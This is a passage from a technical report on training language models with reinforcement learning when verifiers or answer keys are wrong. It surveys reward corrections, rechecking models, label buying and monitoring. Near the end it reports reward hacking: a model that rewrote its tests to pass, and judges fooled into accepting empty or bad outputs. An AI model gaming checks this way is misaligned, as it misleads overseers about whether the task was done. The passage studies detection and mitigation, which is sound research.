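In the test with 50% active wrong keys, fewer than 5% of the answers OLR chose were wrong. Replacing keys with those answers helps when half the keys are wrong, but may not when only 2% are. For example, if 200 of 10,000 keys were wrong, and OLR selected 40% of the problems with right keys and 40% of those with wrong keys, and 3% of its chosen answers in each group were wrong, it would repair about 78 keys and spoil about 118. Under these assumptions, OLR reduces the number of wrong keys only if their original share exceeds the error rate of its chosen answers. The lowest share that Yang and colleagues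 tested was 10%. For a cleaner dataset, it seems safer to use the two conditions to pick keys for a person to check.

Training on majority answers can also do damage that average scores don't show. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models stopped solving 21.6% of problems after such training and newly solved only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

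Another approach adjusts the rewards instead of changing the answer keys. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two such corrections, called backward and forward, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both assume that errors occur randomly at fixed rates.

The backward correction inverts the earlier formula for the average reward, FPR + J × c, where c is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting FPR and dividing by J leaves c:

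corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted rollout gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a correct rollout and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives accepted rollouts a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1, so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with correct labels. In the example, those weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct rollouts and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. The update therefore lowers the probability of wrong rollouts at a rate proportional to J, without dividing by J.

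Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. The survey reports that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the two corrections raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

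### What noise-corrected GRPO gained

El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction, which subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by another constant. They point out that ordinary GRPO cancels this correction when it subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. Their version of GRPO therefore divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation instead. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

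The table shows some of their results with Dr. GRPO and random flips at known rates, as percentages. MATH, like MATH-500, contains competition problems.

| Model and test | FPR, FNR | J | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10, 20 | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40, 50 | 0.1 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10, 20 | 0.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
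| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40, 50 | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30, 40 | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction helped in every row, but it usually recovered less than half of the loss. In one row, the corrected Llama model beat the model trained on clean rewards, a result that removing errors can't explain.

A likely explanation is that the correction also weakens the drift penalty. With one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, subtracting FPR has no effect after Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Because Adam's updates depend little on the gradient's overall size, the correction mainly shifts the balance between the reward and the penalty, much like multiplying the penalty's weight by J. A run with clean rewards and a weaker penalty would test this explanation.

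El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the flips with the real errors of reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the dataset, using known right answers, half of which they had altered to make them wrong. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised scores by 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming.

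GRPO scored 2.7 and 2.8 points higher with the correction, which may be due to chance. The researchers also tested the version of the correction that GRPO cancels, which should match uncorrected GRPO exactly. The scores differed by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points in three comparisons. The researchers took the largest difference, a loss, as evidence that the new divisor is necessary, but by their own proof, something other than the correction must have caused it.

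### Why the correction becomes unstable

As J approaches zero, the backward correction divides by a very small number. The table assumes equal false positive and false negative rates. Its last two columns show how much the corrected reward varies across correct rollouts, and how many correct rollouts are needed to estimate its mean, which is 1, with a standard error of 0.1.

| Error rates | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Standard deviation | Rollouts needed |
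|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 14 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 | 131 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 4.97 | 2,475 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25.0 | 62,475 |

The average is right in every row, but a single group of eight says almost nothing about it in the last two.

Mistakes in the estimated error rates also matter more when J is small. El Mansouri and colleagues had 747 right and 747 wrong answers for estimating the rates. With samples of that size, the standard error of J is about 0.016 (2% of J) when J is 0.8 and 0.026 (26% of J) when J is 0.1. If J is 0.02, the estimate has about a 22% chance of being negative, and dividing by a negative number would train the model towards wrong answers. The flipping experiment showed gains at J = 0.1 using exact rates, which a real project would not have.

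Neither correction can repair wrong keys, which is why the forward one failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments even with the true error rate. If half the tasks have right keys, J is 1 on those tasks. If the other half have wrong keys, and half of the wrong rollouts match them, J is −0.5 there. The overall J is then 0.25, so the backward correction multiplies everything by four. The effective J becomes 4 on the tasks with right keys and −2 on those with wrong keys. The average is now 1, as it should be in theory, but training still pushes the model towards every wrong key. Estimating J separately for each template would reveal the faulty ones, but anyone with enough correct answers to do that could fix the template instead.

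### Rechecking rejected answers

When a checker's main fault is rejecting correct answers, a second model can recheck the rejections. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 examples to decide whether an answer matches the key. The model runs only on answers that the rule-based checker has rejected, and it adds about 6% overhead to training.

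False negatives matter most early in training. At that stage, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for about 50% of problems, while larger language models found none for 35%. The checker therefore rejected every correct rollout on about 15% of problems, which left no learning signal for them. By the end of training, it had rejected at least one correct rollout on about half of all problems.

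TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check, where the models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training set also consisted of problems on which the checker had rejected correct answers, so TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary dataset.

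TinyV compares answers with the stored key, so it can't detect a wrong key. It can also accept wrong answers that rule-based checks had rejected, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported. This gap is serious because a rechecking model of the same kind caused the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw around step 450.

### Buying correct labels

A project can also get correct answers for a few problems during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study how to choose those problems. They start with no answer keys, reward agreement with the majority answer, and get true answers for 20% of the problems.

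The corrective advantage gap measures a label's value by how much it would change the advantages. The gap is the length of A − B, where A is the vector of advantages computed with the true answer and B is the vector computed with the majority answer. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the gap is 5.66, the largest possible, because the true answer reverses the sign of every advantage. If none is correct, the gap is 2.83, because the true answer would only cancel a harmful update. If the majority answer is correct, the gap is zero.

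Computing this gap requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. A small classifier estimates whether each majority answer is right, using the model's internal activations, the spread of answers and their lengths. CARE keeps the majority answers it rates most reliable and gives less weight to those it is less sure of. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE obtains true labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, discards the others, and uses the new labels to improve both classifiers.

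The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

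Buying labels for a random 20% of the problems hardly helped, because wrong majority answers on the other 80% still made training collapse. Part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding doubtful problems, since random buying also did better when the model trained only on the problems with bought labels.

Wang and colleagues tested this on wrong majority answers, not on answer keys that stay wrong throughout training. The same idea should still help when an audit can check only some of the keys, since the auditors can start with those whose correction would change the update most. But checking 20% of the roughly 17,000 training problems means about 3,400 labels per pass, which would take over 280 hours at five minutes each.

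### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Even a correct answer key can reward bad reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to check rollouts from three models that had reached correct answers, and found flawed steps or guesses in 20% to 40% of them. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct-answer rollouts with such flaws stayed near 30%.

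Penalizing these rollouts as heavily as wrong ones improved the model's later results but slowed its early progress. FAPO instead gives sound solutions a reward of 1, flawed ones with correct answers 0, and wrong answers −1. GRPO's comparison within the group then changes how it treats flawed solutions as the model improves:

- With two flawed and six wrong rollouts, the flawed ones get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they were sound.
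- With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the flawed ones get −0.71.

The sign changes once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. Ding and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to find the flaws, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for locating the first error accurately. With the penalty for flawed solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B produced fewer of them and did better on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions at nearly every checkpoint.

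FAPO doesn't protect against wrong answer keys, even though a rollout that matches a wrong key usually contains a flaw. If one rollout in a group of eight matches the wrong key and gets a reward of 0 while the other seven get −1, dividing by the standard deviation still gives the matching rollout an advantage of +2.65.

### Measuring the true reward during training

Any of these methods can fail while the training reward keeps rising, so a run also needs a measure that doesn't depend on them. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward. To measure this, a person or a much stricter checker can re-grade a sample of current rollouts, and researchers can also test the model on a few hundred held-out problems with hand-checked answers. Re-grading gives the cleaner comparison with the training reward because both scores cover the same problems.

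The survey also recommends measuring the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of rollouts, and an audit finds that 5% of the accepted rollouts are wrong and 10% of the rejected ones are correct. Then 3% of all rollouts are wrong but accepted and 36% are wrong and rejected, so the false positive rate is 3/39, or 7.7%. Another 4% are correct but rejected and 57% are correct and accepted, so the false negative rate is 4/61, or 6.6%.

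One early audit is not enough, because the verifier's error rates might change as the model improves. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, so it does not show that the rates change during a run.

Tracking the reward for each template takes almost no extra work, because the training software already has the data. A reward stuck at zero while similar templates improve suggests wrong answer keys or a checker that rejects valid answers. A sudden jump to 1 suggests an exploit, but it can also mean that the model has learned the task. People should therefore use these patterns only to decide which rollouts to read first. This is sensible practice, but this report has no controlled test of it.

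Gupta and Joshi found that a language model was better at spotting artificial examples of cheating when it compared ten rollouts at once. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63, but it still missed most of the subtler examples. In another study, researchers found a direction in Phi-4-mini's internal activations that tracked shortcuts. They then lowered the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. Cheating fell from 99.9% of rollouts to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. That result covers one exploit, in which the model rewrote its tests.

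### When to stop and where to resume

The argument for stopping early is that some runs improved and then declined, as Zhu and Kang's did with wrong answer keys and the coding model's did on unaudited SWE-Gym tasks. Saving the best checkpoint would have kept most of those gains. But these experiments did not compare stopping rules, so choosing a threshold requires judgement.

A reasonable rule is to stop when the trusted score is at least two standard errors below its best value in two consecutive evaluations. On 500 problems with 75% accuracy, that means a fall of about four points. A flat score is a weaker reason to stop, because improvement may only be delayed.

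The checkpoint with the highest measured score will look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.9 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint once, at the end, on a second trusted set avoids this bias.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint helps only if something changes before training resumes, since the same faulty reward will push the model the same way again. Egashira and colleagues tested using a faultless verifier on some of the steps. Another option is to repair the verifier, as Gupta and Joshi did in the experiment where half the runs collapsed because a language model judge accepted empty answers. They collected outputs that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. They report that this prevented all eight collapses across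 two datasets, but a new search found other outputs that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.
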